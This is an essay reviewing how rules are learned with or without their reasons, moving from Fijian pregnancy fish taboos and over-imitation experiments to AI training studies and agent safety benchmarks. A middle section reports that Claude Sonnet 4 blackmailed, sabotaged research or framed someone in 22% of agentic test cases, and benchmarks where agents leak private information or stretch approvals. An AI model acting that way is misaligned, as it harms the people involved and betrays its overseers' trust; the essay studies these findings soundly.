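Henrich and Henrich note that toxicity varies with time and place, and that coral bleaching is probably making ciguatera more common. There is little evidence on whether taboos change in response. In the early 1930s, an anthropologist in Lau, at the opposite end of Fiji, recorded pregnancy taboos on turtles and moray eels under the name that Yasawans use now. Women in Lau also avoided some scorpion fish or lionfish, which nobody on Yasawa eats. On the Pacific island of Tikopia, people ate moray eels for a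 long time after settling there but later stopped, and the eels are now taboo for everyone.

Taboos can therefore differ between places and change over time, but none of these records shows that a change in toxicity came first. The similarity between Lau and Yasawa could mean that the same animals are toxic in both places, or that people kept the old rules regardless of toxicity.

The Yasawan taboos can be corrected because they apply only during pregnancy and breastfeeding. Everyone else keeps eating the fish and learning which kinds make people ill. A permanent ban like Tikopia's prevents people from learning this way.

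### Learning a rule without its reason

When interviewers asked what would happen if a mother ate a forbidden fish, some women said that shark would give the baby "rough skin" and moray eel would give it "smelly joints". Many did not know, because they had never heard of anyone eating the fish while pregnant or breastfeeding. Some said nothing would happen.

About two thirds of mothers could recall a case or two in which breaking a taboo had harmed a baby, but they mostly repeated the same few stories. If women avoided only the animals in those stories, they would still eat rock cod, shark and red snapper.

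A woman could learn little from her own experience. At the rates in the table, and assuming poisonings are independent, a woman who ignored the taboos for all 7.4 years would have a 60% chance of never getting fish poisoning, while one who kept them would still have a 22% chance of getting it. Harm to a foetus would be even harder to trace to a particular meal.

The women learned the taboos mainly from relatives: 77% mentioned their mothers, 61% their grandmothers and 37% their mothers-in-law. Only 4% mentioned their own experience, and all of these women had also learned from others. In two of the villages, 31% had learned from elders outside the close family, and 23% from "wise women", whom villagers respect for their knowledge of medicine and childbirth. People largely agreed on who the wise women were. One received 60 nominations, nearly twice as many as anyone else, and older women with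 a reputation for knowing medicinal plants tended to receive more nominations.

Advice from outside the family matters because mistakes accumulate. If 2% of daughters in each generation failed to learn a taboo and nobody corrected them, only 55% of families would still keep it after 30 generations. Women can repair such losses by checking what they learned at home against what the most respected women do.

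Henrich and Henrich also explain how useful taboos could arise without anyone understanding them. They imagine an island with 20 foods besides the staple, half of them good and half bad. People who eat a bad food are slightly less healthy and successful, so others are less likely to copy their diet. Over generations, the population comes to eat the good foods and avoid the bad ones. Mistakes are more likely to persist for foods with mild effects, because eating them makes less difference to who gets copied.

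In the third village, nobody mentioned wise women and only 8% mentioned elders. About three quarters of the adults there work at a luxury hotel that opened in 1992. Henrich and Henrich suggest that business success may now earn more respect there than traditional knowledge. If so, they expect the village's taboos to diverge from the protective list over the next few generations.

### Copying steps that look pointless

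A learner who understands how a practice works can aim for the same result and leave out the steps that do not contribute to it. When a practice is causally opaque, a protective step can look exactly like a useless one, so a learner who drops every step that seems pointless may drop the protective ones too.

Recipes provide some of the clearest examples. Henrich and Henrich describe how Native American cooks added lye, ash or lime to maize. This releases niacin, a vitamin the body cannot otherwise get from maize. Without this step, people who live mainly on maize risk the disease pellagra, but a cook who skipped it would not notice the missing niacin when eating the meal.

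They also mention cassava processing. Cassava is a starchy root, and its bitter varieties release cyanide when crushed or chewed. Cooks in parts of the Amazon grate the roots, wash and squeeze the pulp, leave it to stand and then bake it. Grating releases the cyanide, and the later steps wash it out or let it evaporate. Boiling the roots can remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, but leave enough cyanide to damage the nerves of people who eat them for weeks or months. A cook who switched to boiling would save days of work and see no sign that anything was wrong.

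Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, tested whether learners copy more when they cannot see how something works. Twelve young chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary, and children aged three and four, watched a person use a stick to get a reward out of a box. The person first removed a bolt and poked the stick into a hole in the top, where it only hit a barrier, then opened a door in the front and used the stick to pull out the reward.

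One box was opaque and the other was clear, so an onlooker could see through the clear one that the stick in the top hole never reached the tube with the reward. Each chimpanzee watched three demonstrations before its first attempt and one more before each of the next two attempts. It then repeated this with the other box. Half the chimpanzees started with the opaque box.

The chimpanzees copied the useless poking when the box was opaque, but left it out when the box was clear and they could see that it had no effect. The children copied it with both boxes, which was less efficient. Horner and Whiten suggest that children may be more susceptible to cultural conventions.

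Children might copy useless actions because they think the experimenter wants them to. To avoid this, *Social Learning in the Real-World* disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. As visitors approached, a team member posing as another visitor opened the box using both useful and useless actions. Most of the children and adults who watched copied every useless action. According to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021), researchers have found this habit in several cultures but not in other apes.

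However, an action that looks useless to the experimenter may not look useless to the learner. *Would dogs copy irrelevant actions from their human caregiver?* points out that making a box transparent may not be enough to show that an action is useless. Some of the children may have thought the poking did something.

These experiments show that people are inclined to copy, but not that copying helps them, because the poking was useless with both boxes. Preparing maize and cassava offers better evidence that copying helps, since the steps that look pointless prevent disease.

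### Why a taboo needs words

A taboo is harder for a child to learn by watching than a skill such as grating cassava. A girl on Yasawa might notice that her pregnant aunt does not eat moray eel when everyone else at the meal does. She might also have seen her aunt refuse all fish earlier in the pregnancy, and she could not tell by watching which refusals followed a rule.

The women easily distinguish the taboos from their own food aversions. They answered readily when Henrich and Henrich asked how they had learned the taboos, but looked at the researchers as if they were crazy when asked how they had learned which foods to find disgusting in early pregnancy.

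Other villagers also enforce the taboos. Most women said that people would be angry with a mother who broke one, and that someone would advise or scold her. Nobody expected a worse punishment. More than half the time, the women added that whoever corrected her would explain that she could hurt the baby. Such correction teaches a learner which omissions matter, even if the explanation is vague or wrong.

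### Useless and harmful customs

The same willingness to follow unexplained rules can keep harmful rules in place. *Food taboos during pregnancy* (Maggiulli, Rufo and colleagues, 2022) analysed 263 taboos from 32 studies around the world. The forbidden foods included eggs, milk, fish and lentils, which can all be valuable sources of protein during pregnancy.

In 24% of cases, people feared a big baby or a difficult birth. In 37%, they feared other physical complications, such as miscarriage. The remaining 39% involved vaguer or less plausible dangers. For example, some people avoided armadillo because they believed it would make the child fearful, and others avoided eggs because they believed the child would be born hairless.

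The Fijian remarks about smelly joints show that a taboo can be useful even when the reason given for it is strange. Maggiulli and colleagues also think that the fear of big babies reflects a real danger, because obstructed labour is a major threat to mothers' lives in parts of Africa and Asia. But they compared foods and reasons, not the health of women who did and didn't follow the taboos, so their results cannot show how many of the taboos help.

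Their final analysis also leaves out taboos without clearly stated reasons, including the Fijian ones. This makes sense in a study of reasons, but it excludes many of the rules for which the argument for faithful copying matters most.

Yasawa has some apparently needless taboos of its own. About a fifth of pregnant women avoid freshwater eels, which are not toxic. Henrich and Henrich suspect that some of these women had heard conflicting advice and extended the taboo on moray eels to a similar-looking animal. Women who avoided freshwater eels agreed with the majority about 87% of the other foods, compared with 93% for women who ate them, which suggests that the women who avoided them had received less clear advice in general.

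Some researchers think that people reconstruct traditions more than they copy them. On this view, learners work out what matters from context and from what they already know, and traditions stay stable because people tend to draw the same conclusions. *Evaluating the relative contributions of copying and reconstruction processes in cultural transmission* (Strachan, Curioni and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a short drum piece. Participants first saw a plain version, then learned the piece from a video of a drummer either demonstrating it for a student or performing it for an audience.

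Both processes played a part. People who learned from the demonstration tended to copy its overall speed. In both groups, however, people's rhythm was closer to the plain version than to the one they had learned from. Strachan and colleagues expect more faithful copying when learners cannot tell which features matter, or when leaving out an important one would have serious consequences. Both conditions hold for the fish taboos. A woman can copy the rule about moray eels if everyone tells her the same thing, but if she hears conflicting advice about freshwater eels, she has to work out the rule herself.

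*The Agential View of Misfortune* (Planer and Sterelny, 2024) raises a different difficulty. In many small-scale societies, people blame illness and accidents on sorcery, which can do enormous harm. Among the Gebusi of Papua New Guinea, about a third of adult deaths were violent, and somewhat more than half of these resulted from accusations of sorcery.

Planer and Sterelny argue that causal opacity does not explain belief in sorcery, because people blame sorcerers even for deaths whose physical cause they understand. They may know that a snake's venom killed a man and still ask who made the snake cross his path. Once the belief is common, social learning can keep it going. Children see adults go to trouble to protect themselves from sorcerers, and anyone who expresses doubt may come under suspicion. Planer and Sterelny do not claim to know how the belief becomes common.

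Even where opacity matters, it can preserve bad practices. Planer and Sterelny note that most folk medicine is ineffective or harmful, and that people rarely find this out because many patients recover anyway. A custom may also last because it is useful for something other than safety. *Opaque Social Instruments* proposes that prehistoric people kept making beads and pigments partly because these helped groups recognise allies and reduce tension, even if the wearers saw them only as beautiful or customary. A taboo's survival is therefore weak evidence by itself that it guards against a physical danger.

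### When faithful copying is the better bet

Suppose a learner thinks that an unexplained rule has a probability p of protecting her. If it does, following it prevents an expected harm B, and following it costs c either way. If she can't find out more, she should follow it when

pB > c.

With p = 5%, B = 100 and c = 1, the rule is worth following even though it is probably useless. If c rises to 10, she should drop it.

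Selection can raise p, because a rule is more likely to protect people if, over many generations, they have tended to copy those who stayed healthy. So it matters whether women still learn from respected elders or only from whoever is nearest. However old a custom is, p should be lower if it spread because it benefited a few powerful people or because nobody dared to question it.

A changing environment lowers p. If the toxin has a 10% chance of moving to other species in each generation and the rule never changes, a rule that certainly works today has a 35% chance of still matching the toxin after ten generations. Henrich and Henrich similarly argue that when conditions change quickly, learners should give less weight to the elderly, who gained their experience in different circumstances.

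Copying also has a greater advantage when trying things out can do harm, and testing a fish taboo could harm a pregnancy. Having to discover everything alone can be fatal. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* recounts how European explorers stranded in unfamiliar places usually starved with plenty of food around them.

Women also give up more under some taboos than others. Yasawans catch dozens of other kinds of fish, so a woman can give up moray eel for a few years and still eat well. A woman who has few other sources of protein gives up much more when she avoids eggs and milk, so she should want better evidence that the taboo protects her. Food is more valuable to Yasawan women when they are breastfeeding, and they respond much as the inequality implies they should. Many go back to eating turtle and shark, but most still avoid the more dangerous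 fish.

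## Prohibitions taught with their reasons

People on Yasawa who scold a mother for breaking a taboo often tell her that she could hurt the baby. Huffman and Laird (1995), in *Flexibly Instructable Agents*, examined what such an explanation can add to a ban. Their program, Instructo-Soar, controlled a simulated robot with a gripper and took English instructions about blocks, tables, buttons and a magnet. One instruction was never to grasp green blocks.

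### A block that may explode

Before storing anything, the program searches for a reason for the ban. It generates a situation in which it could grasp a green block, simulates the grasp using its existing knowledge, and checks for a bad result. It finds none, so it requests an explanation.

If the instructor answers "Trust me", the program assumes that the state it would end up in is bad. It cannot determine which part of that state matters, so it marks the whole description, a green block held in the gripper, as something to avoid. It then rejects any plan to grasp a green block. Huffman and Laird call this guess conservative, meaning that it forbids as little as possible, so the prohibition does not cover a blue block, even a dangerous one.

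If the instructor says instead that green blocks are explosive, the program adds a rule that every green block is highly explosive. Its existing knowledge includes the fact that touching an explosive object can set it off, so the imagined grasp now ends in an explosion. This explains the ban, and the program learns to avoid grasping anything explosive. If someone later says that blue blocks are explosive too, the program will avoid grasping them without another ban.

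The instructor can also lead the program through a grasp one movement at a time, without using the word "grasp". The program closes its gripper around an explosive block, detects that it has reached a bad state, reverses the movement and learns not to close the gripper there again. With a real explosive, this would be too late. Huffman and Laird note that the program could check the effects of every action beforehand. This would suit dangerous settings but take time, and they did not implement it. The "Trust me" rule also describes a bad state, so it should let the program detect the same mistake with a green block after closing the gripper, but only the explanation extends the ban to other explosive objects.

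A single sentence taught the program this property, whereas Bobu and colleagues' robot arm needed a person to guide it by hand. But the sentence worked only because the program already had information about what explosives do, and the sentence gave it no way to detect them. The program still uses colour as a proxy for explosiveness, so if somebody paints an explosive block red, the program will pick it up whichever answer it received.

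### Recipes without garlic

Language models contain information about far more hazards than Instructo-Soar did, but a model trained only on examples of compliance may be unable to report what it has learned to avoid. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on recipes for 900 dishes. A program had replaced garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar with fixed substitutes, and the prompts never mentioned a ban.

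After the training, about 90% of the model's ingredient lists for 100 new dishes contained none of the five, up from 4%. Agarwal then asked the model which ingredients a traditional chef would use that it would avoid. It named an average of 0.16 of the five, down from 0.48 before the training. It also got worse at describing other people's cooking. When asked what a professional chef would use, it included at least one of the five in only 36% of its answers, down from 93%. The model had learned to leave these words out of recipes, whoever was cooking. Adding 20 examples in which the model listed its banned ingredients did not restore its ability to report them.

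This study was small, and Agarwal did not train a version that received a reason for the ban, so it does not show that a reason would have helped. The recipes do illustrate that examples can leave unclear why something is banned and what else the ban should cover. They always replace heavy cream with coconut cream, which suits someone with a milk allergy but not someone advised to cut down on saturated fat. If the reason is an allergy, the cook should also leave out cheese, which was not on the list.

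### Examples with and without explanations

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct comparison, made at Anthropic. The comparison used three tests in which a model working as an agent can pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases on average.

The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses that turned down the unethical option. For another version, they instructed the model, as it wrote its responses, to think carefully about its role, be open, and respect rules and human decisions, then deleted these instructions before training. These responses more often explained why the unethical option was wrong, while the earlier ones had often just ignored it.

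In a third kind of training data, the user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. The table shows how often the model misbehaved after each kind of training. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour with more ethical reasoning | About 29 million | About 3% |
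| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice is the best evidence about unfamiliar situations, because in these conversations the model never had to act in a dilemma itself. The model trained on it also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a broader automated assessment. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the dilemmas resembling the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail but still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. (Those models differed in other ways too.)

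The number of examples does not explain the results, since Kutasov and colleagues found much the same pattern when they cut every dataset to 8,000 conversations. It is harder to separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the responses' general quality. In a final step, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely, and without this step the misbehaviour rate was 19%. But rewriting can improve the advice itself as well as the explanation. A cleaner test would delete only the explanations from the same responses.

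The model could also observe the hazard in these tests. It could read the emails that made blackmail possible, and it already had the concept of blackmail. The explanations changed how much weight it gave to this hazard, whereas Instructo-Soar learned of a property it could not see.

OpenAI says it is also exploring training methods meant to teach models why its principles matter. In October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover. OpenAI still wants some fixed limits. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm includes respecting firm safety boundaries as well as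 considering foreseeable consequences.

### Requirements that users leave unstated

*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) sets 110 tasks for AI agents in nine simulated workplaces. The requests are harmless, and nobody tells the agent what it must not do. In one task, a manager who is about to put an employee on a formal improvement plan asks the agent to book a meeting with that employee. If the agent describes the meeting's purpose in a calendar that the whole company can read, it completes the task but embarrasses the employee.

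Each model tried every task five times. Li and colleagues counted a task as safe only if all five attempts were safe, and an attempt could be safe because the agent stopped to ask. For each task that a model failed, they then classified one unsafe attempt:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks safe on all five attempts | 72.7% | 37.3% | 23.6% | 9.1% |
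| Tasks failed | 30 | 69 | 84 | 100 |
| Did not find the key evidence | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Found a restriction but did not apply it | 15 | 28 | 37 | 41 |
| Stretched an approval too far | 6 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Had the facts but did not infer the restriction | 8 | 29 | 36 | 46 |

Across the four models, missing evidence accounts for only 9 of 283 failures, or about 3%. Unlike a learner that cannot observe the hazard, these agents usually had the evidence they needed and failed anyway.

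The pass rates are lower than they would be on ordinary tasks, partly because Li and colleagues kept only tasks that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, usually failed. The scoring is also strict, since an agent that behaves safely 90% of the time on a task has only a 59% chance of doing so five times in a row. That strictness is reasonable for leaked secrets, because a leak can't be undone.

In an earlier test, agents more often failed to look. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gave 16 models 205 requests on a simulated iPhone. For example, a user who asks an agent to delete old documents presumably doesn't want to lose files that have no backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios. In the 156 partial failures that Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined, agents commonly acted without checking anything that would have revealed the problem. The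 agents could not ask the user, and many of the requirements concerned convenience rather than danger. The models are also older than those in BARC-Bench, so the two tests do not show whether looking or applying is generally harder.

Some low scores may reflect disagreement about the rules. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reviewed 80 safety tests for agents and found that 61% give the agent no explicit instruction to behave safely. The designers of these tests rely on common sense but differ about what it requires. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the people who wrote and reviewed their tasks were mostly researchers and engineers at a workplace in the United States. An agent that breaks one of that workplace's unwritten rules may be following the norms of a different workplace.

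### Guessing the reason behind a detour

A language model could also suggest why people avoid something. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) describes a way to do this for robots that learn from demonstrations. The robot first computes the best path using its current features. The language model compares this path with the person's demonstration, proposes a feature that might explain the difference, and writes code to compute it. The robot adds the feature, recalculates the weight of each feature, and checks its predictions against the demonstrations. If the predictions still don't fit, the process repeats.

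This makes the feature space less fixed. Given a description of nine detours around a red mat and one crossing, a language model could easily suggest that there is sometimes water on the floor, a possibility the learner in the station had no variable for. This explanation fits the ten demonstrations as well as the soft penalty on mats did, but unlike the penalty, it gives the learner a reason to look at the floor.

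The demonstrations can't confirm the guess, however. Wet paint that someone has since covered, or a loose mat that someone sometimes fixes, would lead to the same nine detours and one crossing. If the language model initially assigns water twice the probability of paint, that ratio should be unchanged after all ten demonstrations. The ratio comes from general knowledge about stations, which is useful in a typical station but misleading in an unusual one. The code can calculate the distance to the mat from recorded positions, but it can't calculate wetness from anything recorded.

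A wrong reason can be more dangerous than no reason, because people use reasons to decide when a rule no longer applies. A learner that knows only the ban will keep off the mat, but one that believes the danger is wet paint will start to cross once the paint should have dried, even if a leaking pipe keeps the floor wet. If crossing a dangerous mat does 100 times as much harm as a detour, the learner should cross only when the chance of danger is below 1%, so being 95% sure about the paint is not enough. If the learner instead uses the same guess to add a precaution, such as walking slowly near other mats, it usually risks only a little time.

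Instructo-Soar guarded against some wrong guesses by showing the instructor the conditions it had inferred. When the instructor told it to push the red button to turn on a light, it inferred that the button worked because it was on the same table as the light. The instructor could then add that the button had to be red. An instructor who knows the real reason for a prohibition can correct a language model in the same way. The elders on Yasawa did not know the real reason, so they could not have corrected a wrong theory about the fish.

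Even a correct explanation may not change what a learner does. *Masked IRL* (2025) gave a robot's reward model demonstrations and a spoken or written instruction about what mattered, such as the cup's distance from a laptop. Adding the instruction as another input was not enough, because the model could still rely on accidental patterns. It did as well or better when a language model used the instruction to identify the relevant variables and training discouraged the reward model from relying on the others. This method can stop a learner from relying on a mat when someone mentions water, but it can't supply data about water that was never recorded.

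### What many judges have in common

People who want different things may still agree about danger. In Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, the learner watches many people choose between pairs of behaviours without being told their goals or which choices concern safety. Lin and Brown assume that each person's reward has two parts:

r(s, a, z) = r_user(s, a, z) + r_share(s, a),

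where z stands for the person's own aims. The shared part is −K for an unsafe action and 0 for any other.

If the penalty K is large enough, everyone will prefer any safe behaviour to any unsafe one. Suppose each behaviour lasts 50 steps and a person's own reward is between −1 and 1 at each step. Any safe behaviour then scores at least −50 and any unsafe one at most 50 − K, so a K above 100 guarantees this preference. Lin and Brown prove that a single reward model trained on unlimited comparisons of this kind will rank every safe behaviour above every unsafe one.

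That model will also learn people's tastes, especially those of whoever supplies the most comparisons. Lin and Brown prove that a group supplying more than a certain share of the data determines the entire ranking. With ten possible behaviours, a share above 90% is always enough, and a smaller share may be enough. In their tests with simulated robots, one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, and the model gave too much reward to that group's favourite speed or direction. It still gave safe behaviour a higher reward than unsafe behaviour, but someone using it for a different task would get a robot biased towards the majority's goal.

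Lin and Brown therefore use the comparisons to learn a set of skills, each reflecting what some of the people preferred, rather than adding the learned reward to the new task's reward. They then train a second policy to combine these skills for the new task. Since everyone preferred safe behaviour, the skills should be safe too. In simulation, this method greatly reduced safety violations and did about as well on the tasks as methods that received the true safety signal.

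Having different judges helps the learner separate a shared rule from personal taste, but the learner still has to express that rule using only the recorded variables. Judges who can see water will approve of crossing the mat only on dry days, so no fixed set of unsafe actions fits their choices.

Judges who differ in how much the hazard threatens them could reveal more about an unstated reason. If travellers in boots with a good grip walk over the mat while everyone else avoids it, the danger is probably slipping rather than wet paint. On Yasawa, only pregnant and breastfeeding women avoid moray eels, which suggests that the danger concerns babies, even to an observer who has never heard anyone mention babies. To use these differences, the learner would have to record who was pregnant or what shoes people wore. Lin and Brown's model assumes that a danger is the same for everyone, so it would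 treat the differences as personal preferences and discard the best clue to the reason.

### Knowing about a hazard without detecting it

Suppose a staff member tells the learner in the station that people avoid the mat because the floor is wet. The learner now knows the right reason, but it still can't tell whether the floor is wet today.

Knowing the reason for a prohibition tells the learner what to look for. A clock and a cleaning schedule can help it judge whether a floor that dries within half an hour of mopping is still wet, though they would be no help with red mats. Rain outside and the way people place their feet become relevant too. Engineers who know the reason can install a moisture sensor instead of recording everything and hoping that something helps. An office agent can often just look up what it needs to know, such as whether a file has a backup before deleting it.

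A sensor has to be good enough for the decision, though. Suppose the floor is wet one day in four, and a moisture sensor detects 90% of wet floors and wrongly reports water on 5% of dry ones. When it reports a dry floor, the chance that the floor is wet is

(0.25 × 0.1) / (0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.95) = 3.4%.

If crossing a wet floor does 100 times as much harm as a detour, the learner should cross only when the chance that the floor is wet is below 1%. The chance is still above that limit when the sensor reports a dry floor, so the learner should go around. With a sensor that detects 99% of wet floors, the chance after a dry report falls to about 0.35%, and the learner can cross.

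A learner without a good sensor can ask someone who can see the floor, as the blind-spot methods do when situations look alike. If it knows the reason for the ban, it can ask whether the floor is wet, which a busy member of staff can answer more easily than a general request for help. If nobody is there to answer, the learner has to treat the floor as wet. It will then behave on that mat as it would have under the unexplained ban, but it will also avoid a puddle that someone points out on the stairs.
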